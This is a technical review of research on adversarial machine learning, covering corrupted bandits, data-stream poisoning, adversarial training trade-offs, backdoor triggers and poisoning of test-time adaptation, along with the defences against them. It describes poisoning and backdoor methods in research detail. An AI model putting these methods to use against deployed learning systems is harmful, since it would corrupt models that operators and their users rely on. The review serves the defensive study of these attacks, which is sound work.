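An advertising platform chooses which advertisement to show on each page, and it learns how popular each one is only by showing it. Researchers call this a bandit problem. Lykouris and colleagues describe how click fraud can disrupt the learning. A bot repeatedly makes searches that bring up a competitor's advertisement and never clicks on it, so the platform concludes that nobody is interested.

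Bandit researchers measure a learner by its *regret*, the reward it misses by not choosing the best option every time. Lykouris and colleagues measure the attack by a corruption budget, C. They take the largest change the attacker made to any option's reward in each round and add these up. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so corrupting one round adds at most 1 to C.

Many standard algorithms try every option for a while and then permanently drop those that seem worse. An attacker can get the best option dropped by corrupting a number of early rounds proportional to the logarithm of the total number of rounds. Lykouris and colleagues defend against this by running several copies of such an algorithm in parallel. The fastest copy handles most of the rounds but tolerates little corruption. Slower copies receive only a small random sample of rounds, and so only a small share of the corruption. When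 a slow copy rules out an option, the faster ones drop it too.

Some loss is unavoidable. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, proved that an attacker can make any algorithm lose an amount proportional to C, even one that knows C in advance. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, came close to this limit without knowing C. Their algorithm's regret is at most about

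√T + C

One approach is to run several base algorithms, each of which assumes a different amount of corruption, and pick one at random in each round. If an algorithm that assumes little corruption does much worse than a more cautious one, the learner stops using it. But the more corruption a base algorithm tolerates, the more regret it has when there is little corruption.

This bound holds for problems with a limited number of states and actions, even if the attacker can change both the effects and the rewards of actions. It also holds for linear bandits, in which an option's reward is a weighted sum of its features. For some more complex problems, Wei and colleagues achieve it only with algorithms that take too long to run. Their efficient algorithm has a bound of about √((1 + C)T).

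Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, took the opposite approach and treated every change as real. Their algorithm runs copies of a learner over periods of different lengths, so that short runs can detect large changes quickly and long runs can pick up small ones. They compare it with a learner that chooses the best option in each round, even as the best option changes. Its regret is at most about the smaller of

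√(LT) and √T + B^(1/3)T^(2/3)

where L is the number of stable periods and B is the total size of the changes between them.

Corruption is a kind of change, so this algorithm also has some protection against attacks. Wei and colleagues note that the bound becomes about √T + C^(1/3)T^(2/3). The table compares the two algorithms over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the second row, there is no attack, but one option's average reward rises by 0.5 halfway through and stays at the new level.

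| Situation | Algorithm that follows every change | Algorithm built for corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with C = 1,000 | 101,000 | 2,000 |
| One lasting, genuine change | 1,400 | 251,000 |

The figure of 101,000 applies to an attacker who spreads the corruption thinly over many rounds. If the attacker used it all in 1,000 separate rounds, the bound with L would give roughly 45,000. If the same corruption came in one unbroken block, the figure would be only a few thousand, because the algorithm would adapt to the false change and then soon adapt back when it ended.

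Wei and Luo's algorithm handles the genuine change easily because the change creates only two stable periods. But each of the 500,000 rounds after the change counts as corrupted by 0.5 under the corruption bound, so C = 250,000. Wei and Luo point out more generally that a constant number of changes can correspond to a number of corrupted rounds proportional to T.

These figures are guarantees, and an algorithm may do better, but it can still lose a lot. Suppose one option has an average reward of 0.5 throughout, while another averages 0.4 in the first half of the rounds and 0.9 in the second. An algorithm that permanently dropped the second option early on would lose about 0.4 per round in the second half, or 200,000 in total.

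A known limit on the attacker's budget, C, would help the learner tell an attack from a real change. An attacker can move the average of n observations by at most C/n. If C is at most 1,000, then ignoring random noise, corruption alone cannot explain a rise of 0.5 in the average of more than 2,000 observations. A learner could wait that long and then follow the change. With a limit of 100,000, it would have to wait for more than 200,000 observations. But operators rarely know the limit.

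### Dropping large updates

*Online Robust and Adaptive Learning from Data Streams* (Fukushima, Nitanda and Yamanishi, 2020) offers a compromise that designers can tune. Its algorithm, SRA, calculates how much each new data point would change the model. If the change exceeds a threshold, γ, SRA ignores the point. Otherwise, it makes the change, scaled by a step size, ρ. A lower threshold gives more protection against odd data, and a larger step size makes the model adapt faster.

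They describe this as a trade-off between "robustness" and "adaptivity", but by robustness they mean insensitivity to outliers, which in their work are random noise rather than data chosen by an attacker. Their results therefore do not directly measure security.

Fukushima and colleagues derive a formula for the best step size at a given threshold:

ρ = (d₀ + 1) exp(−γ²/M²) / (2L(1 − α)γ)

Here α is the share of the data that is not noise, and d₀, L and M are constants that depend on the problem. (L and M have different meanings from those above.) A higher threshold lets in larger errors, so it requires a smaller step. More noise also requires a smaller step.

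They tested the algorithm on streams of 20,000 numbers, of which 1% were random noise between −20 and 20. The rest clustered around 0.5 and −0.5 until step 10,001, when the clusters moved to 1 and −1. Of the five thresholds they tried, from 1 to 15, the best was 3, with a step size of 0.0116. A threshold of 1 worked about as well before the change but noticeably worse after it, so a designer who tested only on stable data could easily have missed the difference.

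Like Kloft and Laskov's detector, SRA can ignore a sudden genuine change but accept a gradual attack. With the best settings, each accepted point can move the model's stored statistics by at most 3 × 0.0116, or about 0.035, so an attacker needs a long series of points to do much harm.

### Hiding or exaggerating a real change

An attacker can also interfere during a real change. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two kinds of poisoning in data streams. In *instance-based* poisoning, the attacker inserts individual false points, for example by changing their labels. These points may not look like a change, but they can slow the learner's response to a real one or make it overreact. In *concept-based* poisoning, the false points form a consistent pattern. This can make the learner adapt when there is no real change, or adapt in the wrong direction when there is one. In the worst case, it cancels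 the adaptation completely.

Suppose the true average of some feature rises from 0 to 10, and an attacker supplies 30% of the data. If the attacker's points lie around −23, the overall average stays close to 0, so a learner that tracks it does not adapt. Points around 27 would move the overall average to about 15, well above the true value. A filter for outliers might catch these extreme points, but an attacker who supplied half the data could hide the change with less extreme points, around −10.

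Many systems use a separate drift detector to decide when to adapt. It typically compares recent data or errors with older ones. At the first signs of change, the system starts storing new data and training a replacement model on them. If the signs become strong enough, the replacement takes over. An attacker who imitates a change can therefore trigger the switch and supply the new model's training data.

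Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing drift detectors cannot distinguish real changes from fake ones, because they measure only how different the new data are. They also reject treating all unfamiliar data as hostile, because a learner that did so could never adapt. Their own detector uses a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the stream, and it detects change from a trend in the reconstruction errors. Its training method reduces the influence of suspicious points. They report that it resisted poisoning well in their experiments. However, they assume that a genuine change becomes steadily more common in the stream, while attacks come and go and make up only a small part of it. The assumption about the size of attacks may not hold on a quiet site, where an attacker may be able to supply a substantial share of the data, as the calculations for web traffic showed.

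A detector can still make an attack harder if it responds to different features of the data than the model it protects does. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors used alongside them, so an attacker may need to plan for both.

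A drift alarm is weak evidence of an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026) poisoned models for networks of internet-connected devices and examined the alarms from EDDM, a common detector that monitors the distance between a model's successive errors. Some alarms coincided with poisoned data, but these were a small share of the total. When the attack changed labels, there was no clear overlap between the alarms and the poisoned data.

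## Experiments on fixed models: resisting attack and coping with natural change

Attackers can still try to evade a fixed model, so its designer has to decide how strongly it should resist, and that decision can affect its robustness to natural change. Experiments on fixed models therefore provide a baseline, because any conflict between security and robustness that appears in them arises without learning during deployment. The designer can measure this conflict before release.

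### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that work well on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce:

minimise over θ: the average of max ℓ(x + δ, y; θ), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is a perturbation and ε is the largest perturbation allowed. Training alternates between the two parts. The algorithm first changes the pixels in several small steps that raise the loss, keeping the total change within ε, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. If ε is 8/255, each colour value can change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, which people barely notice.

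The extra steps make training slower, and the result is usually less accurate on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). A normally trained network classified 92.20% of unaltered test images correctly but none of the attacked ones. After adversarial training with ε = 8/255, it classified 79.57% of unaltered images and 41.93% of attacked ones correctly. Using unaltered images for half of each training batch raised accuracy on unaltered test images to 84.72% but lowered it on attacked ones to 37.56%.

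### Useful features that are easy to manipulate

Tsipras and colleagues explain the loss with an invented classification task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Many weak features each have mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each alone predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time, but the sign of their average is correct 99.9% of the time, so a normally trained classifier relies on the average. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move each weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attacker can't reverse the strong feature, because a change of 0.06 won't turn +1 into −1. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, so the resulting classifier is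 right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

Even a better classifier cannot avoid this choice. In 5% of ordinary cases, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones point the other way. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data can be wrong in at most a fifth of these cases, so it must usually follow the weak features when the two disagree. The attack creates the same disagreement in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, but there the weak features are wrong. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of those cases right, or 19% of all cases. As with the backup software and the intruder, two situations produce the same data but need opposite answers.

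If δ now stands for the error rate on ordinary data, any classifier in this example has an accuracy under attack of at most 19δ. Accepting 96% accuracy on ordinary data raises this limit to 76%. More training data would not raise it, because the limit comes from the task itself.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) disputes whether the example involves proper attacks. In some inputs, the strong feature already points to the wrong label before the attack. After the attack, all the evidence in such an input supports that label, so choosing it is arguably not an error by the classifier. This objection depends on how one defines an attack, and the paper acknowledges that other definitions may lead to different conclusions.

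### Whether the loss of accuracy is inevitable

The example matters in practice only if real data resemble it. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that common image collections do not. They measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image of a different class, defined as the largest difference in any single colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212, while a typical attack changes each value by at most 0.031. In all four collections they examined, the smallest distance was at least three times the size of a typical attack, after they removed a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

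If every pair of classes is more than 2ε apart, an image that an attack has shifted by at most ε is still closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that assigned each image to the nearest class would be right on both ordinary and attacked images. Yang and colleagues prove that such a classifier exists and conclude that the trade-off is "not inherent". Their theorem doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues' earlier one, because the classes in the earlier example overlap.

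However, the proof uses the distance to every possible image of a class, and a learner has only a sample. The trade-off did appear in Yang and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiments, where normal training gave 93.81% accuracy on ordinary test images and adversarial training gave 83.51%. But the adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of its ordinary training images correctly, so much of the loss came from failing to generalise to new images.

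Yang and colleagues therefore added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one part, to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary images against consistency under perturbation. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, adding dropout raised accuracy on ordinary images from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. Normal training with dropout reached 96.66% on ordinary images, which left a gap of 2.56 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the gap was more than seven points.

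More data might narrow the gap too, since some theoretical work finds that learning to resist attack takes more examples than learning to be accurate. But in Tsipras and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when examples were scarce, particularly on handwritten digits, and reduced it once the training set was large enough.

The 2020 result from Yang and colleagues is strong evidence that the trade-off is avoidable on clean benchmark images with small perturbations. But they warn that curated benchmarks "may lead to a false sense of security" and that such perturbations are only a small part of what an attacker could do.

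### Misleading backgrounds

A model can be accurate on ordinary test images without being robust. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested directly whether adversarial training makes models worse at coping with natural change. They suspected that this training makes models rely more on backgrounds. For example, boats usually appear on water, so a model that relies on the water to recognise them may miss a boat in a garage.

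Their theory uses a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and the attacker can change the input by a total of ε, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes (the ℓ2 norm). A model that uses a single feature can then be off by ε. If the model weights four features equally, the attacker has to spread the change across them, and the error falls to ε/2. Adversarial training can therefore favour background features simply because they give the attacker more features to change.

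The argument is weaker when the attacker can change every feature by ε at once (the ℓ∞ norm). Spreading the weight across features then doesn't help, and the model starts to rely on background features only if they vary on a larger scale than the relevant ones, so that a change of ε has little effect on them.

The researchers then examined 20 adversarially trained networks. They covered two network sizes, both norms and five attack strengths, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two tests separated different kinds of change:

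- ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar corruptions, which affect objects and backgrounds alike. Adversarially trained models did worse here, but only in proportion to their lower accuracy on ordinary images.
- ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects that people took at home, with unfamiliar backgrounds, angles and rotations. Here the models lost more than their lower ordinary accuracy would explain.

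ObjectNet changes several things at once, so Moayeri and colleagues also used images in which only the background differed. With ImageNet-9, they compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Switching to random backgrounds reduced the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, by 9.7%. The version trained against the strongest ℓ2 attacks lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models lost more accuracy than their normally trained counterparts, compared with five of the ten ℓ∞ models.

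The Waterbirds test gave a similar result. In its training images, 95% of land birds appear on land and 95% of water birds on water. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models lost more accuracy than normally trained ones.

The 18.9% figure comes from an extreme model, whose accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was only 56.13%, compared with 75.80% after normal training. The background effect generally shrank with weaker adversarial training. Some wider networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks relied less on backgrounds than normally trained ones, which the theory does not explain.

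Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied when adversarial training improves robustness to changes in the data and when it harms it. They trained linear classifiers on artificial data with one reliable feature and one misleading feature, then tested them on data where the misleading feature no longer predicted the label. When the misleading feature was moderately correlated with the label in training, ℓ∞ perturbations generally improved robustness. When the correlation was very strong, they helped only if the reliable feature was easier to learn. On this account, adversarial training can harm robustness on one data set and improve it on another.

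### Medical images, where both improved

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, measured ordinary accuracy, accuracy on corrupted images and accuracy under attack on five medical collections. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from almost nothing to between 57% and 74%. It also helped with corruptions such as blur and changed contrast on four of the five collections, although it reduced accuracy on unaltered images:

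| Collection | Training | Unaltered images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue samples) | Normal | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST (tissue samples) | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Normal | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Here resistance to attack and robustness improved together, at the expense of accuracy under unchanged conditions. This is probably because blur or noise also destroys the fine patterns that an attacker can manipulate. To confirm that such patterns are useful, Mouton and colleagues trained networks on images in which only these patterns matched the label. The networks reached 59.24% accuracy on PathMNIST, where guessing would give about 11%.

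The corruptions were artificial, and the images were only 32 pixels wide. Mouton and colleagues did not train their normal models on corrupted images, which might have given much of the same benefit with less computation. They also did not test images from a different hospital, where a model could fail because it had learned marks specific to the first hospital.

### Planted triggers

A model that resists evasion can also be easier to poison before release. In a *backdoor* attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images of one class. The finished model then classifies images containing the trigger as that class, but otherwise behaves normally.

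Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, placed a small patch in the corner of 5% of the training images and left their labels correct. They then compared normal and adversarial training on the same poisoned data:

| Data | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under evasion attack | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Normal | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
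| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Normal | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features that adversarial training favours. A model that ignores faint patterns relies more on conspicuous ones, and a patch that always appears with the same class is conspicuous and highly predictive. According to the paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020), this change in features describes the finding more clearly than a general trade-off between two kinds of resistance.

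Later work supports the narrower reading. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that the result depends on the perturbations used in training. On CIFAR-10, training against small shifts in pixel positions cut the success rate of a patch trigger from 100% to 3.03%, probably because the shifts distort the patch. This training worked poorly against a faint picture blended over the whole image, but ordinary ℓ∞ training stopped that trigger. Combining the two methods reduced the average success rate of seven triggers from 97.24% to 2.44%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 94.41% to 81.60%.

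Repairing a model after training can also help. Weng and colleagues reconstructed likely triggers and retrained their adversarially trained ImageNet model to ignore them, which lowered the attack's success rate from 65.4% to 1.1%. A provider can do this before releasing a fixed model, but a model that keeps learning from its users can pick up new triggers after the repair.

### Recent measurements

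The loss of accuracy still appears in 2026 experiments, although some of the models are old. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a normal and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, both released in 2020, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The normal model was right and the adversarially trained one wrong on 10.00% of the photographs, while the reverse was true for 4.28%. The adversarially trained model's gains on some photographs thus partly offset its losses on others, leaving a net loss of accuracy of 5.7 percentage points.

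When the researchers filtered out fine detail, the normal model correctly classified 31.8% of the images in this 4.28%. Some features that adversarial training discards are therefore harmful even without an attack. The 4.28% alone would not show that fine patterns misled the normal model, because any two models disagree about some images.

Robustness has become harder to measure as training sets have grown. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that data collected from the web already contain blur, compression and most of the other corruptions in ImageNet-C, so a good score on that benchmark may only show that a model was trained on them. On the paper's newer distortions, the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. Both benchmarks test robustness, and a good score on either is no evidence that a model can resist an attacker.

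Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, adapted a pretrained image model to new tasks and measured how well it resisted attack and coped with natural change. They produced 231 models using seven methods of further training. On Caltech256, a collection of images of everyday objects, several methods reached about 90% accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% at around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. They also trained models on one style of image, such as sketches, and tested them on others. Robustness to the change in style rose and fell with ordinary accuracy.

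The attacks were very small, changing each colour value by at most one brightness step, and training included no defence against them. Even so, the later training steps improved accuracy while reducing resistance to attack, without any poisoned data. Someone who monitored only accuracy and performance on new styles would have seen no reason to stop at step 400.

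## Experiments on classifiers that update while in use

Tests before release can't fully capture the conflict between robustness and security in a model that keeps learning during use. To measure that conflict, an experiment has to compare an updating model with a fixed one, both with and without an attack. Many studies measure only the damage from an attack, which shows that updating is risky but not whether a designer should avoid it.

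### A network monitor that relearned every week

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, poisoned a monitor for a backbone network, which carries traffic between distant sites. The monitor records the volume of traffic on every link at five-minute intervals. One flow of data usually crosses several links, so their volumes rise and fall together, and a few patterns account for most of the normal variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these patterns by looking for the directions in which the data vary most. The monitor keeps four of them and raises an alarm when they leave too much of a new measurement unexplained:

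‖y − PPᵀy‖² > threshold

Here y lists each link's volume as a difference from its average, and the columns of P are the four directions.

The monitor learned its PCA directions from the previous week's traffic, so an attacker who planned to flood one route could send extra traffic of varying volume along it a week early. PCA would then treat large swings on that route as normal, and less of the flood would be left unexplained.

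The experiments used traffic from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. After learning from clean data, the monitor missed 4% of attacks. Poisoning that increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% doubled this rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. These results are for an attacker who can observe traffic at the site where the flow begins. A poisoning method that did not use this information was less effective.

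The attack was stronger when spread over several weeks. When the attacker increased the volume by 5% from week to week, three weeks of poisoning gave a 50% chance of evasion. A follow-up, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009), found that gradual poisoning needs much less extra traffic and only moderately more time.

Keeping more than four directions did not protect the monitor. The group's later defence, ANTIDOTE, changes how the monitor measures variation. PCA uses the variance, which squares each value's distance from the mean, so a few extreme values can dominate it. ANTIDOTE uses the median distance from the median. For the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the variance is 2 and the median distance is 1. If the last value becomes 20, the variance rises to 68, but the median distance stays at 1. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold to allow for more extreme values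 in normal traffic. The group reported that poisoning had little effect on the resulting model. However, a median also gives little weight to the first days of a genuine change, while the new traffic is still in the minority.

The 2008 experiment measured only harm. It compared poisoned retraining with clean retraining, and did not include a monitor that kept its original model.

### Detectors in industrial plants

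Poisoning may be harder when the data come from a physical process. Industrial plants use detectors that learn how sensor readings normally move together, and operators retrain them as the process changes. In 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors resisted poisoning better than image classifiers or malware detectors. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) tested this on more data and on a simulated chemical plant.

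The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. To limit false alarms, it raises an alarm only if the largest error across all sensors stays above a threshold for a whole period, such as ten readings in a row. It retrains only on data that raised no alarm.

The attacker controls one or more sensors and wants the detector to accept a particular false reading later, such as a low water level in a full tank. Until then, no poisoned reading can trigger an alarm. The retrained detector also must not raise alarms about normal operation, since that would expose the attack. In a running plant, the controller reacts to the false readings and changes the process, which can make the poisoning easier to notice or less effective.

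Kravchik and colleagues nevertheless report that their attacks worked, so the extended study supports only part of the earlier conclusion. A controller that keeps responding made the simulated system difficult to poison, but it does not make a detector safe to retrain on unchecked sensor data. The researchers assumed that the attacker knows everything about the detector, which they consider realistic because states sponsor many attacks on such plants.

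The study also gives an example of the difference between robustness and security. Installing several sensors for the same quantity protects a plant if one breaks, but an attacker can often reach all of them because they are in the same place and usually come from the same supplier.

To show that retraining helps, Kravchik and colleagues cite another team's experiment, in which the data from one testbed changed so much between two recording periods that a detector trained on the older data became useless. Retraining solved the problem. The evidence that retraining helps and the evidence that it does harm therefore come from different experiments.

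### How test-time adaptation works

Test-time adaptation allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can run the same image classifier with and without it. The usual methods rely on the network's normalisation layers, which put each internal feature on a common scale:

output = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

Here z is the feature's value, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are parameters that the network learns in training. A fixed model always uses the μ and σ of its training images.

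To adapt, the model first recalculates μ and σ from the current batch of inputs. Suppose a feature had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, but fog reduces these to 3 and 1. A foggy image with a value of 4 is one standard deviation above the average for foggy images. A fixed model calculates (4 − 5)/2 = −0.5 and treats the value as below average. With the new statistics, the result is (4 − 3)/1 = 1, which is the input the later layers were trained to receive when a feature is one standard deviation above average.

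Many methods then also adjust γ and β. TENT, a widely used one, has no labels to learn from, so it makes the model's predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to class j. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, while 90% and 10% gives 0.33. TENT takes a gradient step that lowers the average entropy of the batch. This helps if the model's most likely answer is usually right. If it is wrong, the step strengthens the mistake.

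TENT recalculates μ and σ for every batch, so unusual inputs affect these statistics only once. Changes to γ and β carry over to later batches. Another method, DUA, keeps a running average of the statistics as well:

new μ = (1 − a) × old μ + a × current μ

This has the same form as the average-out rule for Kloft and Laskov's detector, with a in place of 1/n. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) used settings in which a starts at about 0.1 and falls towards 0.005, which is like lengthening the window from 10 images to 200.

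Cong and colleagues also measured the benefit of adaptation. A fixed ResNet-18, a common image network, classified 93.00% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 64.80% of images with heavy artificial fog. TENT raised accuracy on foggy images to more than 80% after ten batches of 200 images, and DUA raised it to 76.50% after only ten images. Test-time training (TTT) adapts a network by training it to predict how far each image has been rotated. Adapting to 1,000 images raised the TTT network's accuracy in fog from 71.40% to 81.9%.

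### What poisoned inputs cost

Every image in a batch affects μ and σ, so one user's images can change the predictions for another's. In the foggy example, suppose a fifth of the batch consists of malicious images that give the feature a value of 13. The mean rises to 5 and the standard deviation to 4.1. The harmless image with a value of 4 now has a normalized value of −0.24 instead of 1, although nobody has altered the image.

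Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, tested this kind of attack on six adaptation methods, all of which clearly improved accuracy on corrupted images when there was no attack. For a method that only recalculates μ and σ, 40 malicious images in a batch of 200 raised the error rate on the other images from 10.73% to 28.02% on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised it from 47.79% to 79.03%.

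Attackers needed fewer images to change the prediction for one chosen image. On ImageNet-C, ten malicious images in a batch of 200 made the model give that image the attacker's chosen wrong label in at least 92.8% of trials with every method tested. But the attacker in these tests knew the model's current parameters and could see all the other images in the batch, which in practice might require an insider.

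Wu and colleagues also tested a defence that mixes the statistics from training with those of the current batch:

μ = τ × training μ + (1 − τ) × batch μ

It treats the variance the same way. At τ = 1, the statistics are those of a fixed model, and at τ = 0 they come entirely from the batch. Raising τ generally made the attack less successful, and it reduced accuracy on corrupted images only when τ was above about 0.6. Up to that point, the designer could gain security with almost no loss of robustness. An attacker could still overcome the defence by controlling more of the batch.

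The attacker in Cong and colleagues' study had much less information. The attacker knew which adaptation method the model used and had images similar to its training data, but could not see the model's parameters, its outputs or other users' images. Ten poisoned images still reduced the accuracy of one TTT model from 76.20% to 41.83%. In another test, where only a tenth of the incoming images were poisoned, accuracy fell by 6.13 percentage points. The loss was probably smaller partly because harmless images kept undoing some of the poisoning, as ordinary traffic did in Kloft and Laskov's simulations.

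Both studies show that a model can adapt successfully to corrupted images and still be easy to poison. Neither settles how much an ordinary outsider could harm a busy service, because Wu and colleagues gave the attacker more information than an outsider would have, and some of Cong and colleagues' tests delivered all the poisoned data at once.

### Attackers with realistic knowledge

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that such assumptions exaggerate the risk. Their attacker knows the model's original parameters, which are often public, but cannot see its current parameters or other users' images. The attacker uses the service's answers to keep a private copy of the model roughly up to date. Poisoned batches arrive between ordinary ones while the model adapts.

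The experiments tested seven adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C at the highest level of corruption. The table shows the error on ordinary users' images, with the poisoned batches spread evenly over time. The last column gives the highest error that any of seven attacks caused.

| Model | Error without attack | Highest error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 43.81% | 43.81% |
| TENT | 19.72% | 73.86% |
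| RPL | 21.00% | 72.40% |
| EATA | 18.03% | 45.20% |
| TTAC | 17.41% | 34.00% |
| SAR | 18.94% | 26.80% |
| ROID | 16.37% | 19.12% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 18.34% |

Most other studies lack this comparison. TENT's error is 24 percentage points lower than the fixed model's without an attack and 30 points higher under the strongest one. TENT would therefore have the lower average error if such attacks were under way for less than about 44% of the time in use. But a lower average would matter little where a single period of 74% error could cause serious harm. CoTTA and ROID don't present this trade-off in these tests, because each has less than half the fixed model's error even under attack.

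The methods that resisted poisoning best share some precautions. Su and colleagues added these one at a time to a simple method that only minimises entropy, and measured the error under the stronger of two attacks. The error fell from 73.86% to 46.24% when the method ignored inputs with uncertain predictions. Requiring consistent predictions on altered versions of each image reduced it to 24.01%, and adding a slowly moving average of the model's parameters reduced it to 20.22%. The average keeps 99.9% of its old value at each update, so a single poisoned batch has little influence on it.

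CoTTA and ROID, which both use averaging, had the lowest errors without an attack as well, even though a slower model should take longer to follow genuine changes. Because these errors are means over a long stream of images, they could still hide a slow start after each change in conditions. On this benchmark, much of the conflict came from the crude way TENT and RPL learn, and better methods improved both robustness and security.

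The attacker in these tests had realistic knowledge but generous resources. The attacker poisoned half of all inputs and could change each colour value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual limit of 8/255. A weaker attacker would probably do less damage, which strengthens the case for CoTTA and ROID, but an attack designed specifically against them might do more.

The results also depend on the data. On ImageNet-C, all four methods tested stayed more accurate than the fixed model under every attack. On CIFAR-100-C, TENT had an error of 60.25% without any attack, compared with 46.23% for the fixed model, so adaptation can make a model less accurate even without poisoning. One of the attacks reduced TENT's error to 33.87%.

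Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, warn that adapting models can collapse to almost zero accuracy without anyone noticing, since there are no labels to reveal it. They propose an alarm that goes off when

L > U + tolerance

L is a cautious lower estimate of the model's average error since release, and U is a cautious upper estimate of its error before release. The alarm estimates L without labels by counting how often the model's predictions are too uncertain. It sets the uncertainty cut-off by testing each updated model on a stored set of labelled examples.

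This gives operators evidence about the current model instead of the one they originally tested. But the alarm depends on the average error, so an attack that affects only a few inputs might never trigger it.

### Attacks on chosen inputs

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, studied such an attack, which aims to make the model misclassify only inputs that contain a trigger pattern while its other predictions look normal. Unlike in Weng and colleagues' backdoor attacks, the original model is clean, and the trigger's effect comes from other inputs that the attacker supplies while the model adapts.

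The researchers put triggers on 5% of the images and tested five adaptation methods on three data sets with two kinds of trigger. Under attack, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to between 67% and 97% of the images with triggers, and to more than 80% in 25 of the 30 combinations. Without the attack, it gave that label to fewer than 4% of them. The attacker knew the original model but not the adaptation method, and could not see other users' images. The attack required the attacker's images to be in the same batch as the images with triggers.

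Under the newer attack, the mix of predicted labels on CIFAR-10-C stayed close to normal. An earlier attack, which did not single out marked inputs, caused a spike in one label. An operator who monitored only how often each label appeared could therefore miss the newer attack. This check does not use the correct answers, so a normal mix of labels does not prove that accuracy on unmarked images was unaffected.

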